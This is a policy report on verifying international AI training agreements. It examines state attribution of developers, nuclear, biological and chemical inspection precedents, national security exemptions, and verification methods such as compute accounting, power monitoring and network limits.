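A later trade treaty, published on the UK government's website, uses the same three thresholds. An official can usually check them using company records, without proving that a minister gave an order.

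The definition has a narrower purpose than the rules on attribution. It identifies companies that must buy and sell on commercial terms and whose government support must not harm other members. *The Dual-role Doctrine in the CPTPP* (Ma, 2026) calls the chapter the most advanced framework of its kind, partly because it covers state companies as both recipients and providers of such support. When a state company uses governmental authority delegated to it, the government must ensure that the company acts consistently with the agreement, but the chapter does not make everything a state company does an act of the state.

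An AI agreement that copied this definition would miss some important developers. The definition covers a company only if its main activities are commercial, meaning aimed at profit. Japan's trade ministry, METI, explains that an enterprise that only recovers its costs does not meet this condition. A wholly state-owned laboratory that publishes its models for free might therefore fall outside the definition. The chapter also excludes government procurement and lets state companies supply services exclusively to their own government for governmental functions. These exceptions make sense in a trade agreement, but in an AI agreement they would exclude much of the secret military work that might worry another country's inspectors.

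The three thresholds also do not cover golden shares that carry only a veto. The 2018 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has a broader definition that includes companies a government can control through a minority stake.

### Why foreign courts can hear claims against state companies

State immunity is the rule that one country's courts do not normally judge another country's government. Courts once applied it to almost everything a foreign state did. As governments began to run shipping lines, banks and trading companies, the rule became unfair to private businesses, because a state buyer could break a contract and claim immunity. Most countries now limit immunity to governmental acts. The United States passed a law setting this limit in 1976 and Britain did so in 1978. A similar Chinese law took effect in January 2024.

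American courts decide whether an act is commercial by its nature rather than its purpose, so a contract to buy chips is commercial even if a ministry wants the chips for defence. The CPTPP requires each member to let its courts hear civil claims against foreign state companies over commercial activity in that member's territory, at least where similar claims against private companies are possible. A customer could therefore probably sue a Gulf state's AI company abroad for failing to provide computing power the customer had paid for.

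Losing such a case would not make the government liable for the company's debts, or the company liable for the government's. Harvey-Hills (2013), in *State-Owned Companies Are Not the State*, describes a creditor of the Democratic Republic of Congo that tried to collect from Gécamines, a mining company wholly owned by the Congolese state. In 2012 the Privy Council in London, Jersey's final court of appeal, ruled for Gécamines. It presumed that a state company with its own management and budget was separate from the government.

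Immunity and attribution are also different questions. If a ministry itself signs a commercial contract for a training run, it may lose immunity from a lawsuit over the contract, but the run is still an act of the state under Article 4. A government could not avoid responsibility under an AI treaty just by calling its training run commercial.

### How the tests apply to AI developers

In the table below, the Gulf laboratory could be a public research institute or a separate company, and the government's stake in OpenAI is hypothetical.

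| Developer | Articles on State Responsibility | WTO "public body" | CPTPP state-owned enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not in general, but yes for a training run that Beijing ordered or effectively controlled | Probably not. State-linked investors own only about 5%, and there is no public evidence that DeepSeek uses governmental authority | No. Its founder controls most of the votes |
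| Wholly state-owned Gulf laboratory | Yes if local law makes it part of the government. If it is a separate company, only when it uses public powers or acts under orders or control | Probably, if the government gives it public tasks and directs its work. Ownership alone is not enough | Yes if it mainly sells services for profit, but no if it mainly does non-commercial research |
| American developer doing classified work | Not for its ordinary products, but possibly for a secret project that officials direct in detail | Probably not. Selling to a government does not give a company governmental authority | No. Private investors own it |
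| OpenAI with a 5% government stake | No, unless the government ordered or effectively controlled a particular act | No, without other evidence of governmental authority | No, unless the deal also let the government appoint most of the board |

The tests' results differ most for the Gulf laboratory, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. It may well be a state organ, but as a research institute it might not be a state-owned enterprise under the CPTPP definition. The results could be reversed for Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN. As a business that the state's wealth fund controls, it probably meets the CPTPP definition, but its acts would not automatically be attributed to Saudi Arabia under the Articles on State Responsibility.

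For the American developer, the answer depends largely on the act in question. If the National Security Agency uses a private company's model to search for weaknesses in a foreign network, the search is the agency's own act and doesn't need to be attributed to the state through the company. But training the model would normally remain the company's act unless the government had ordered or controlled it. Parties to an agreement that limits training would therefore need evidence about how the developer built the model, as well as how the government later used it.

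DeepSeek's position is similar. China's intelligence law requires companies to cooperate, which gives Beijing potential control over them, as the Defense Production Act gives Washington over American companies. The judgment on the contras suggests that attribution would require evidence that the government had used this control in the particular case. The tests would also not cover a developer in either country that did what officials wanted without an order because it feared losing chips or contracts.

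Inspectors also need an answer before a visit, so that they know whom to notify and whose permission to ask, whereas a court decides after a breach whether a particular act was the state's. The CPTPP test suits inspectors better, although it is less accurate about who actually controls a training run.

Governments may favour whichever test suits them. In the WTO case, the United States argued for ownership and control, while China argued for governmental authority. An ownership test for AI developers would cover China Mobile and HUMAIN but currently none of the leading American companies. A test of governmental authority would cover few leading developers in the United States or China. Either test alone would leave out many of the important ties between states and developers.

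### What a treaty drafter could do

Drafters do not have to accept the general rules. Article 55 of the Articles on State Responsibility gives way to special rules of international law, so a treaty can set its own test. The new test should be explicit, because the International Court of Justice applies the ordinary rules of attribution unless a treaty clearly departs from them. For example, an AI agreement could treat a training run as the state's own if the government did any of the following:

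- held a majority of the developer's shares or votes, or could appoint most of its board, whether or not the developer aimed at profit
- ordered the run, or used a veto or other special right to decide whether it went ahead
- paid for most of the run in order to obtain the model for its own use
- kept the run secret from the national authority or international inspectors on security grounds

Under this test, all the Gulf laboratory's runs would count as the state's. A classified run at the American developer probably would too, but its ordinary commercial runs would not. DeepSeek and OpenAI would remain private unless one of the other conditions applied. Without careful wording, the third condition could make a university's research count as a state project because a public grant had paid for the computing.

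The treaty could also presume that a government is responsible for the acts of any developer that meets the ownership condition, unless the government produces board minutes and computing records showing that the developer acted independently. This would put the burden of producing documents on the side that holds them. The American presumption at the WTO failed partly because the subsidy agreement did not provide for one, so drafters would have to write theirs into the treaty. For a laboratory that is legally part of the government, the presumption would be a weaker rule than Article 7, so the treaty should exclude those laboratories from it.

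Disclosure would make any of these tests easier to apply. The CPTPP requires members to list their state-owned enterprises and, on request, to give details of government shareholdings, special voting rights and officials on the board. The OECD considers such lists useful where complicated ownership structures hide the extent of state control, but warns that their value depends on how state-owned enterprises are defined. An AI agreement could require the same information, along with disclosure of government orders that affect training runs. Governments would probably resist disclosing those orders, since some would be secret. A duty covering every developer in a state's jurisdiction, like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, would depend less on such disclosures.

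## How have inspectors dealt with companies run by the state?

A government that hides forbidden work inside a company is unlikely to declare it, but inspectors have sometimes found such work, mostly by following tips from defectors and exiles and by taking physical samples. The Soviet Union ran part of its biological weapons programme through a pharmaceutical organisation, and Iran tested uranium centrifuges in a workshop it described as a watch factory. Ownership matters less to chemical weapons inspectors, because a site's obligations depend on the chemicals it handles.

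### Biopreparat and its defectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. In 1973 the Soviet government founded Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly worked on such weapons. Its institutes had ordinary scientific names and supposedly belonged to a ministry for the medical industry.

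Western governments grew suspicious after 1979, when anthrax escaped from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. By the mid-1980s American and British intelligence agencies had gathered a good deal of evidence. But it took a defector to get their leaders' attention, according to *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) by David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the inspections that followed.

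Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989. President George Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, with what Pasechnik had told them. In 1990 Gorbachev invited American and British experts to visit Biopreparat.

No treaty gave the visitors a right of entry, so they had to negotiate everything, including the size of the team, the length of each visit and the boundaries of each site. The long negotiations gave Soviet officials time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

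In January 1991 the team visited four institutes that Pasechnik knew well. At Obolensk, officials used quarantine rules as an excuse to keep the visitors away from the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing aerosols, the fine airborne particles that can spread disease. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted they were studying smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad the hosts claimed their aerosol chambers were for agricultural projects and their milling machines ground salt. The visitors could not examine documents, and the two sides argued over samples.

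A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, later confirmed that the hosts had deceived the team. He was a deputy director of Biopreparat and had taken part in the visits on the Soviet side before he moved to the United States. His senior post had given him a better overview of the organisation than Pasechnik had.

### The Trilateral Agreement

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement known as the Trilateral Agreement. Russia agreed to open any non-military biological site to visitors at any time, as long as they respected commercial secrets. In principle, the visitors had to give only 24 hours' notice.

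A May 1993 procedure required the host to explain the site's products and research and to provide staff who could discuss the site's history. It also introduced managed access, in which the host may hide secrets but must still show that it is following the rules.

American and British teams visited Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, and Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. At the first three sites they saw evidence of biological work since 1975, including large-scale production in hardened buildings, aerosol chambers and space for filling weapons. The safety equipment also exceeded what the sites' current work required. Kelly thought the evidence confirmed the intelligence assessments but was not a "smoking gun".

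Legal boundaries between organisations also limited what the teams could inspect. The agreement entitled them to only four sites in each round, and the plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their locations with other suspicious organisations. The parties eventually defined each site by its legal identity, so a team inspecting one organisation could not fully explore the buildings next door. Russia offered to open the neighbouring sites only if the visitors gave up others on their list.

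Russia insisted on return visits. In early 1994 its experts inspected two Pfizer sites and a government animal-disease centre in the United States, then a private vaccine company, Evans Medical, in Liverpool. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. According to Kelly, the drug industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a draft system for verifying the convention.

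Private ownership made the American sites harder to open to inspectors, but it may have made the visits more revealing. Kelly thought the Russian government facilities had clearly prepared for their visitors, whereas the inspections of private American companies were closer to surprise inspections.

The visits ended because Russia would not open its military sites or give a full account of its past programme, and because the other governments lost interest. Biopreparat was only a peripheral part of the programme, and Kelly believed that the armed forces were still hiding the rest. Britain and the United States gave Russia a confidential account of their former programmes in April 1994, but Russia's account that October fell well short of what they expected. By then both Western governments had other business with Moscow that seemed more likely to succeed. The last recorded step was a letter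 from Russia's foreign minister in April 1996, which the American secretary of state never answered.

Kelly worked for the British government, and the teams' reports were still secret when he wrote, so his account is one side's version. But Yeltsin's admission and the testimony of two senior defectors make his main claim hard to doubt.

### From a plant's records to an IAEA inspector

The IAEA's nuclear inspectors have firmer rights than Kelly's team had, because they work under standing agreements. In 2024 they covered more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to the IAEA. State companies run many of these, but every operator reports through the same chain.

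1. The operator measures the nuclear material that enters, leaves or changes form, and keeps the records.
2. The national authority turns those records into reports for the IAEA. They cover changes in stock, the results of each stocktaking, and the balance between the two. The authority must also describe a new facility before any nuclear material enters it.
3. IAEA inspectors compare the reports with the operator's original documents, such as shipping papers. They also weigh containers and analyse samples themselves.

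The basic calculation resembles a shop's stock check:

opening stock + arrivals − departures = stock on the books

stock on the books − measured stock = material unaccounted for

Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 150 kg. Its books should show 1,050 kg. If inspectors find 1,047 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Small differences are normal, because scales are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes. A difference too large for these causes to explain requires an investigation.

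The second step is weaker where one organisation both runs the plants and reports on them. The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, which runs the country's civilian nuclear programme, has its own regulatory division, according to NTI's *Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI)*.

Inspectors also depend on the state to report to them. In November 2025, five months after military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA's director general told its board that Iran had still not reported on the affected facilities and the material in them (IAEA, 2025).

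### The watch factory in Tehran

The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran owned the Kalaye Electric Company, which looked like an ordinary business. Its name means "electric goods", and Iran described it as a watch factory that also made a few centrifuge parts, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Kalaye Electric* (2005). Centrifuges are fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, publicly named the workshop on 20 February 2003.

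IAEA officials raised the workshop with Iran the same month. Iran admitted making centrifuge parts there but denied using any nuclear material. In *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2003), the IAEA accepted that Iran did not have to declare a workshop that only made parts. It asked to visit because Iran had promised to be open. The table draws on that report and two later ones with the same title, from August and November 2003.

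| Month in 2003 | What Iran allowed | Iran's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| February | No visit | Such visits and samples were compulsory only under an additional protocol, which Iran had not accepted |
| March | A visit to part of the site, with one building closed | The building was a store and nobody had the keys |
| May | A visit to the whole workshop, but no samples | None recorded for the lack of samples |
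| July | Still no samples | Iran wanted to propose a comprehensive solution to all the questions about enrichment |
| August | Samples, after considerable changes to the premises | Iran was turning the store into a laboratory |

Iran's legal argument in February had some merit if its description of the workshop was true. But if Iran had enriched uranium there, the workshop was a nuclear facility that it should have declared. The inspectors' right to enter therefore depended on whether Iran had done so, which they could establish only by going in.

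Meanwhile, inspectors had found a discrepancy elsewhere, in the roughly 1,005 kg of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges enrich) that Iran had secretly imported in 1991. When they checked the containers in March 2003, one of the two small cylinders was lighter than Iran had declared, and 1.9 kg was missing from the two together. Iran blamed leaking valves and later added that summer temperatures in the store reached 55°C. IAEA centrifuge experts also doubted that Iran could have developed the centrifuges at its Natanz site from published information and computer simulations without testing them with the gas.

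The samples from August helped to settle the matter. Inspectors take such samples by wiping surfaces with cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in any uranium particles collected. The particles can survive cleaning and rebuilding. The Kalaye samples contained low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything in Iran's declared stock. The IAEA told Iran about the results on 16 September.

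In a letter of 21 October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at Kalaye. Its officials later confirmed that the missing 1.9 kg had gone into those tests, and said that the tests had reached only 1.2% uranium-235, compared with about 0.7% in natural uranium. Earlier in October, they had told inspectors that the workshop's centrifuges had been scrapped. At the end of the month they produced the machines, which they had stored elsewhere in Tehran. Iran Watch's *Pars Trash Company* identifies the hiding place as the premises of a Kalaye subsidiary.

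The IAEA filled some of the remaining gaps by interviewing the man who had led the centrifuge research from 1992 to 2001. Detailed technical reports and uranium accounts were not available, but he gave the inspectors his personal notebooks.

Iran claimed that the highly enriched particles in the samples had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. The IAEA left that question open in November 2003, but in 2005 it reported that the evidence tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the particles. The agency also reported in November 2003 that it had so far found no evidence that the undeclared work was part of a weapons programme. Iran had still broken its safeguards agreement by hiding the tests and the uranium used in them.

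A government can also change a site's owner before inspectors examine it. The Institute for Science and International Security studied documents from an Iranian nuclear archive that Israel seized in 2018. The documents describe how officials began transferring Gchine, a uranium mining site, from a military programme to the civilian atomic organisation on 18 March 2003. Iran told the IAEA that Gchine had always been a civilian site. Iranian officials have dismissed the archive as a forgery. If the documents are genuine, a register showing only the current owner would have misled the inspectors.

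Iran signed an additional protocol in December 2003. Such protocols let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) enter a location within 24 hours, and sometimes within two, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. The IAEA used that power 183 times in 2018. But the right to enter does not guarantee a useful visit. When inspectors visited Iranian centrifuge workshops in January 2004, their hosts would not let them use their own cameras or electronic equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Restricted Inspectors, IAEA Says*.

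### Chemical plants, whoever owns them

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. It bans chemical weapons and also covers ordinary factories that could help to make them. A state-owned fertiliser company and a private drug company have the same duties if they handle the same chemicals in the same amounts, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects both.

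The convention's three lists, or schedules, rank chemicals by risk. A fourth category covers plants that make other organic chemicals, because many of these plants could switch to making more dangerous ones. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) gives the number of inspections in each category in 2025.

| Category | What it covers | Inspections in 2025 |
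|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemical weapons such as nerve and blister agents, with few peaceful uses | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Key ingredients for those weapons, with some commercial uses | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Toxic chemicals and ingredients that industry uses widely | 10 |
| Other chemical production | Plants making unlisted organic chemicals | 130 |

These 200 inspections took place in 39 countries. The OPCW planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but in March 2026 its director-general warned that travel costs, insecurity and restrictions in some countries might prevent it from completing that year's programme.

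Each country must declare its relevant chemicals and sites every year. Plants send their figures to the national authority, which combines and forwards them to the OPCW. Britain, for example, submitted its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*. A plant has to report only if it handles more than a set amount, which is one tonne a year for most Schedule 2 chemicals and 30 tonnes a year for Schedule 3 chemicals.

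The OPCW usually gives 48 hours' notice of a Schedule 2 inspection and five days' notice for Schedule 3 sites and other plants. In India, escorts from the national authority, NACWC, reach the plant first and help it prepare. The plant then briefs the inspectors and shows them around, which NACWC says should take no more than three hours. The inspectors check whether the declaration is accurate and whether the site's work complies with the convention. They may examine records and equipment but seldom analyse samples. In 2025 the OPCW planned and completed only six missions with sampling.

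### How managed access works

Inspectors may need to enter places that contain trade or military secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host protect those secrets during an inspection, which is called managed access. Its most detailed rules for managed access cover challenge inspections, which any member can request at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation.

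A company might cover a control panel that displays the temperature and pressure of a secret process, but let inspectors test the liquid in the tank. Inspectors can use equipment with "blinded" software, which reveals only whether a chemical relevant to the convention is present. *The OPCW at five* (Mathews, 2002) describes this equipment and some early disputes over access. By October 2002 inspectors had recorded eight cases in which they could not see enough of a Schedule 2 site to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals. In five other cases they could not see enough records to confirm that nobody had diverted the declared chemicals. The parties later resolved all these cases.

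Managed access needs a cooperative host. Kelly thought it failed in Russia because the hosts' explanations for what they hid were not credible, so each restriction increased suspicion. Governments have also been reluctant to use their strongest right under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is to request a challenge inspection. No member is known to have requested one.

### What the chemical system misses

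Rules that cover state-owned and private companies alike still need a government to apply them. The United States, which has a large private chemical industry, did not submit its industrial declarations until 2000, three years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, so inspectors spent more of their time elsewhere. According to Mathews, Germany complained on behalf of the European Union that 64% of the Schedule 2 inspections in 1998 had taken place in the EU. In late 2025, 62 members still had incomplete implementing laws or none, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). These gaps could matter especially for private firms, because a government may need a law to compel them to comply.

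Routine inspections are also poor at finding sites that a government has left out of its declaration. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW later verified the destruction of the chemical weapons it had declared. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors visited more sites, collected documents and interviewed people from the old programme. They confirmed that the former government had deliberately left parts of the programme undeclared. By March 2026 the OPCW had identified more than 100 places that might have played a role, and had visited 20 of them since March 2025.

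Evidence can also be lost while inspectors wait for access, even after insiders have come forward, as happened in Syria. In August 2025, experts from the old programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors could not travel there safely until January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said somebody had removed them on 24 December and a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, inspectors saw pieces that may have come from the cylinders. The loss does not prove a cover-up, since the new government had generally cooperated and it opened an investigation.

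### What an AI agreement could borrow

The Russian visits suggest that an AI agreement should define a site by its buildings and equipment rather than by the legal identity of the company being inspected. Otherwise, a developer could put a forbidden training run in a subsidiary next door. Ownership records would still help inspectors decide which sites belong together. At Kalaye, these records could have linked the workshop to the atomic organisation, and might also have led inspectors to the subsidiary that hid the centrifuges.

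The Kalaye case also suggests that inspectors need some right to visit undeclared sites without first having to prove a violation. The right would need limits, because a rival could use it to look for trade secrets. Pfizer's reaction shows that companies may resist even when their own government has agreed to a visit. Drafters could therefore settle the rules for giving notice, taking samples and protecting secrets before anyone makes an accusation, which Kelly's team was unable to do.

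All these cases involve violations that somebody eventually discovered. A programme that stayed secret would leave no comparable record, so these cases cannot show how often inspectors miss one.

### Why computing is harder to check

The uranium at Kalaye helped inspectors because it left particles that survived changes to the building and because it could not disappear. A cylinder that weighed less than expected was therefore a sign that somebody had used the contents. A chip, by contrast, does not get lighter when it trains a model, and engineers can copy the finished model to another building without changing the original.

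Of the 1,005 kg of uranium gas that Iran imported, 1.9 kg went missing, or about 0.19%. If a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips hid the same proportion of its work over 30 days, the hidden work would equal all the chips running for about 80 minutes. At half their rated speed, the chips would perform about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, enough for a training run that the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require a state to report beforehand. Inspectors found the missing uranium 12 years after Iran imported it. To find 80 minutes of secret computing after the fact, they would probably need honest logs or detailed electricity records.

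Chemical inspectors have another advantage over AI inspectors, since a test for a banned chemical can give a yes-or-no answer without exposing the rest of a company's process. Permitted and forbidden training runs can use the same chips and perform much the same calculations, so AI inspectors may have to examine code or data to tell them apart.

AI training hardware is easier to check than the centrifuges Iran tested at Kalaye. The largest test Iran admitted there used 19 machines, which it could hide in another building. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips and a large supply of electricity, so its hardware would be much harder to hide or move.

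Checking what a developer does with those chips is more like checking a biological laboratory. Scientists can grow a new stock of bacteria from a small sample, much as engineers can copy a model. Biopreparat's equipment also had peaceful uses, and Kelly's team relied heavily on defectors to understand what it saw. An AI agreement could make such help less dependent on luck by letting inspectors interview engineers in private and by protecting those who report a violation.

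## Can inspectors check a developer that does secret government work?

Inspectors can only partly check a developer that does secret government work. They could count the chips in a secret computing hall, measure its electricity use and limit its network connections without learning what the work is for. They would usually need closer access to tell permitted training from forbidden training, and governments are least willing to give that access at secret sites. Europe's two main legal texts on AI avoid the problem by excluding most national security work.

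### What the European exemptions say

A national security exemption takes military, defence or intelligence work outside a law or treaty. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, *Article 2*. The exemption applies to any type of organisation, so it covers a private developer working for an army as well as the army itself.

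The word "exclusively" limits the AI Act's exemption for military and national security systems. Under the Act's introductory notes, a system with both military and civilian purposes stays covered, and a military system becomes covered if somebody later uses it for civilian work or policing. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security, which is exempt, is hard to separate from public security, which the Act covers. The EU had little room to go further because its founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, as an EU proposal published by EU Monitor notes. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended other parts of Article 2 in July 2026 but did not change this exemption.

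The AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a broader exemption. Under Article 3(2) of the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a country need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The work only has to relate to national security, so a project that also had civilian uses might qualify. The exemption is given on the understanding that the work respects international law and democratic institutions, so Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) slightly overstates it by calling it a "blanket exemption". However, no outside inspector has a right to check whether the work meets that condition. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the treaty without any such condition.

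Article 3(3) of the convention exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training normally comes before release, so much of it would fall outside the convention even if it had nothing to do with defence. Neither European text caps training, however, so these exemptions weaken them less than they would weaken a treaty that did.

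### How aviation and nuclear agreements handle government work

The Chicago Convention of 1944, which created ICAO, covers civil aircraft and excludes state aircraft. Under Article 3, an aircraft is a state aircraft if it is "used in military, customs and police services", whoever owns it. A state-owned airline's passenger jet is therefore civil, while a private plane that an army hires to carry troops may be a state aircraft. The Convention still requires governments to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their state aircraft, and to get permission before flying those aircraft over another country.

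A similar test for AI would cover a state-owned laboratory's commercial chatbot and exclude a private developer's classified project. But a data centre can switch from commercial to military work without any visible change, while other governments can often see what an aircraft is doing.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to accept safeguards, but all five have signed voluntary agreements with the IAEA. Each government lists the sites eligible for inspection, and the IAEA chooses among them. The American agreement excludes activities of direct national security significance and lets the government add or remove sites.

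Under the voluntary safeguards agreements of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, inspectors can confirm that material at a chosen site stays in peaceful use, but not that the country has no secret weapons work. They do not need to, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts that these states have nuclear weapons. Under an AI agreement that capped everybody's training, inspectors would need to confirm that no country was secretly training above the cap. If the agreement copied the voluntary system, the United States and China could each choose which of their data centres inspectors saw.

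The IAEA's model text for other countries contains a narrower exemption. A state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as fuelling a submarine. It must tell the IAEA, agree with it on the period or circumstances of the withdrawal, and keep it informed of the total quantity and composition of the material. The IAEA learns nothing secret about the submarine, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. Australia and Brazil, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have begun talks with the IAEA about such an arrangement. An AI agreement could similarly let a state keep a project's purpose secret while requiring it to disclose how many chips the project uses and for how long.

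### How a project could leave the rules

A government could take a project outside an agreement by reclassifying it, without moving its chips or changing its code. If the agreement covers only civilian purposes, the government could make the defence ministry the project's official customer. If the agreement lets each state choose which sites inspectors may visit, the government could remove the project's data centre from its list.

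Some reclassifications would be honest, since armies need secret computing. A government that could not protect that computing would probably refuse to sign an agreement. But inspectors would see the same paperwork for honest and dishonest reclassifications, and the evidence that could distinguish them would be secret.

Returning a project from military to civilian status creates another problem. Suppose a developer trains a model under a military exemption and a year later turns it into a commercial product. The EU's AI Act would apply to the product from then on, which is reasonable for a law about what people sell and use. If a treaty that capped training also applied only from then on, it would be too late, because the training would already have happened without an inspector present.

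### 30,000 secret chips in one data centre

A mixed-use site is a data centre that runs both commercial and secret government work. In an invented example, a site has 100,000 AI chips, and the government declares 30,000 of them secret. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, close to the rated speed of an H100. Chips rarely reach their rated speed, so the calculation assumes 40% of it. The calculation covers 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds.

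30,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 9.3 × 10^25 operations

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The secret chips could perform about nine times 10^25 operations in 90 days. The Act might not apply to a purely military model, but its threshold is still useful for comparison. The table also includes the two limits from Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

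| Limit | Operations | Time the 30,000 chips would need |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty: report the run in advance | 10^22 | 14 minutes |
| Draft treaty: run forbidden | 10^24 | 23 hours |
| EU: systemic risk presumed | 10^25 | 9.6 days |

These figures describe what the hall could do, but its chips might spend all 90 days running a finished model for intelligence analysts and do no training.

The exemption also weakens checks on the rest of the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator keeps a register of its chips' work, lets inspectors test the register, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. (A chip-hour is one chip working for an hour.) At the speeds assumed here, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. The secret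 hall has 64.8 million in 90 days, enough for nine such runs. Inspectors therefore couldn't rule out such a run even if the operator accounted for every hour of the other 70,000 chips.

A much smaller exemption would still matter. About 3,200 chips, or 3.2% of the site, could reach 10^25 operations in 90 days.

### When the government may be the one cheating

A government can hide a training run more easily than a company, which has to deceive its own government. The government may control the electricity records, customs data and police that inspectors would otherwise rely on. Two overviews of verification methods start from this case. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, assume that one party is actively trying to conceal unauthorised training or data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to be closely involved in major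 AI projects and treat well-resourced states as the main threat.

Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods of verifying compliance by the cooperation they require. A rival government can use five without the other country's permission: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three require access to data centres, chip factories or developers. The last two, tracking chips' locations and having chips report forbidden uses automatically, require countries to agree on how manufacturers build chips. Each method has weaknesses, so they recommend combining several.

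The paper also suggests limiting what inspectors see. They might get enough access to confirm that no unauthorised training is taking place, but not enough to learn which tasks the chips perform. This applies the managed-access principle to computing, and whether it works depends on how much inspectors can measure from outside.

### Counting chips and measuring power

Inspectors could start by counting the chips in the hall used for secret work. They could record each chip's identification number before the hall opened, then watch the doors with cameras so that nobody could add or remove chips unnoticed. From the count, inspectors could work out the hall's maximum computing power, but not what it was used for.

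Arms control offers a precedent for monitoring a site's boundary. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors monitored former missile plants. Scher and colleagues describe how the inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray large vehicles that left, but could not enter the plants. This approach might work for a sealed computing hall, although chips are much smaller than missiles.

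Live video could replace some visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) examines ways to check that exported American chips are where their buyers say they are, and describes these checks as a way to test methods for later treaties. One method is a live video tour in which an auditor directs the person holding the camera. The paper rates such tours as relatively established but relatively invasive. A military might object to live video from inside a secret data hall but allow it at the entrance.

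A power meter gives a rough measure of how heavily the chips are used. At about one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, the secret hall would draw roughly 30 megawatts and use 64,800 megawatt-hours in 90 days. If the meter recorded only a tenth of that, chips running at the same efficiency could have done at most about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU threshold. Wasil and colleagues warn that such estimates may reveal only large violations.

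More detailed power readings might show what kind of work the chips are doing. In training, thousands of chips typically calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Chips that answer separate requests from users don't share a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses this difference in a statistical test of whether training has replaced some of a site's declared work. In the paper's model, training produces a clear signal at one frequency and ordinary use does not. But the signal disappears if the site's power equipment filters out that frequency.

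Researchers have also begun to test the idea on real hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current flowing into one Nvidia H200 chip, including periods when training was hidden among declared user requests. A military hall could hold 30,000 chips, far more than the one tested. Even if inspectors detected training there, they would also need to know how many chips took part and for how long, because a small permitted run and a large forbidden one can produce the same pattern of current.

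Governments may resist detailed readings of power use, since a sudden rise at a military data hall could reveal that an operation had begun. A monthly total would reveal less but would do little to help inspectors distinguish training from other work.

### Limiting and recording network traffic

Inspectors could try to make a large training run impractical instead of watching for one. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while a finished model needs only enough capacity to receive questions and send answers. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose fast connections within small groups of chips (128, for example) and very slow connections between the groups. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would check the connections by looking at the cables and would not need to see the developer's code.

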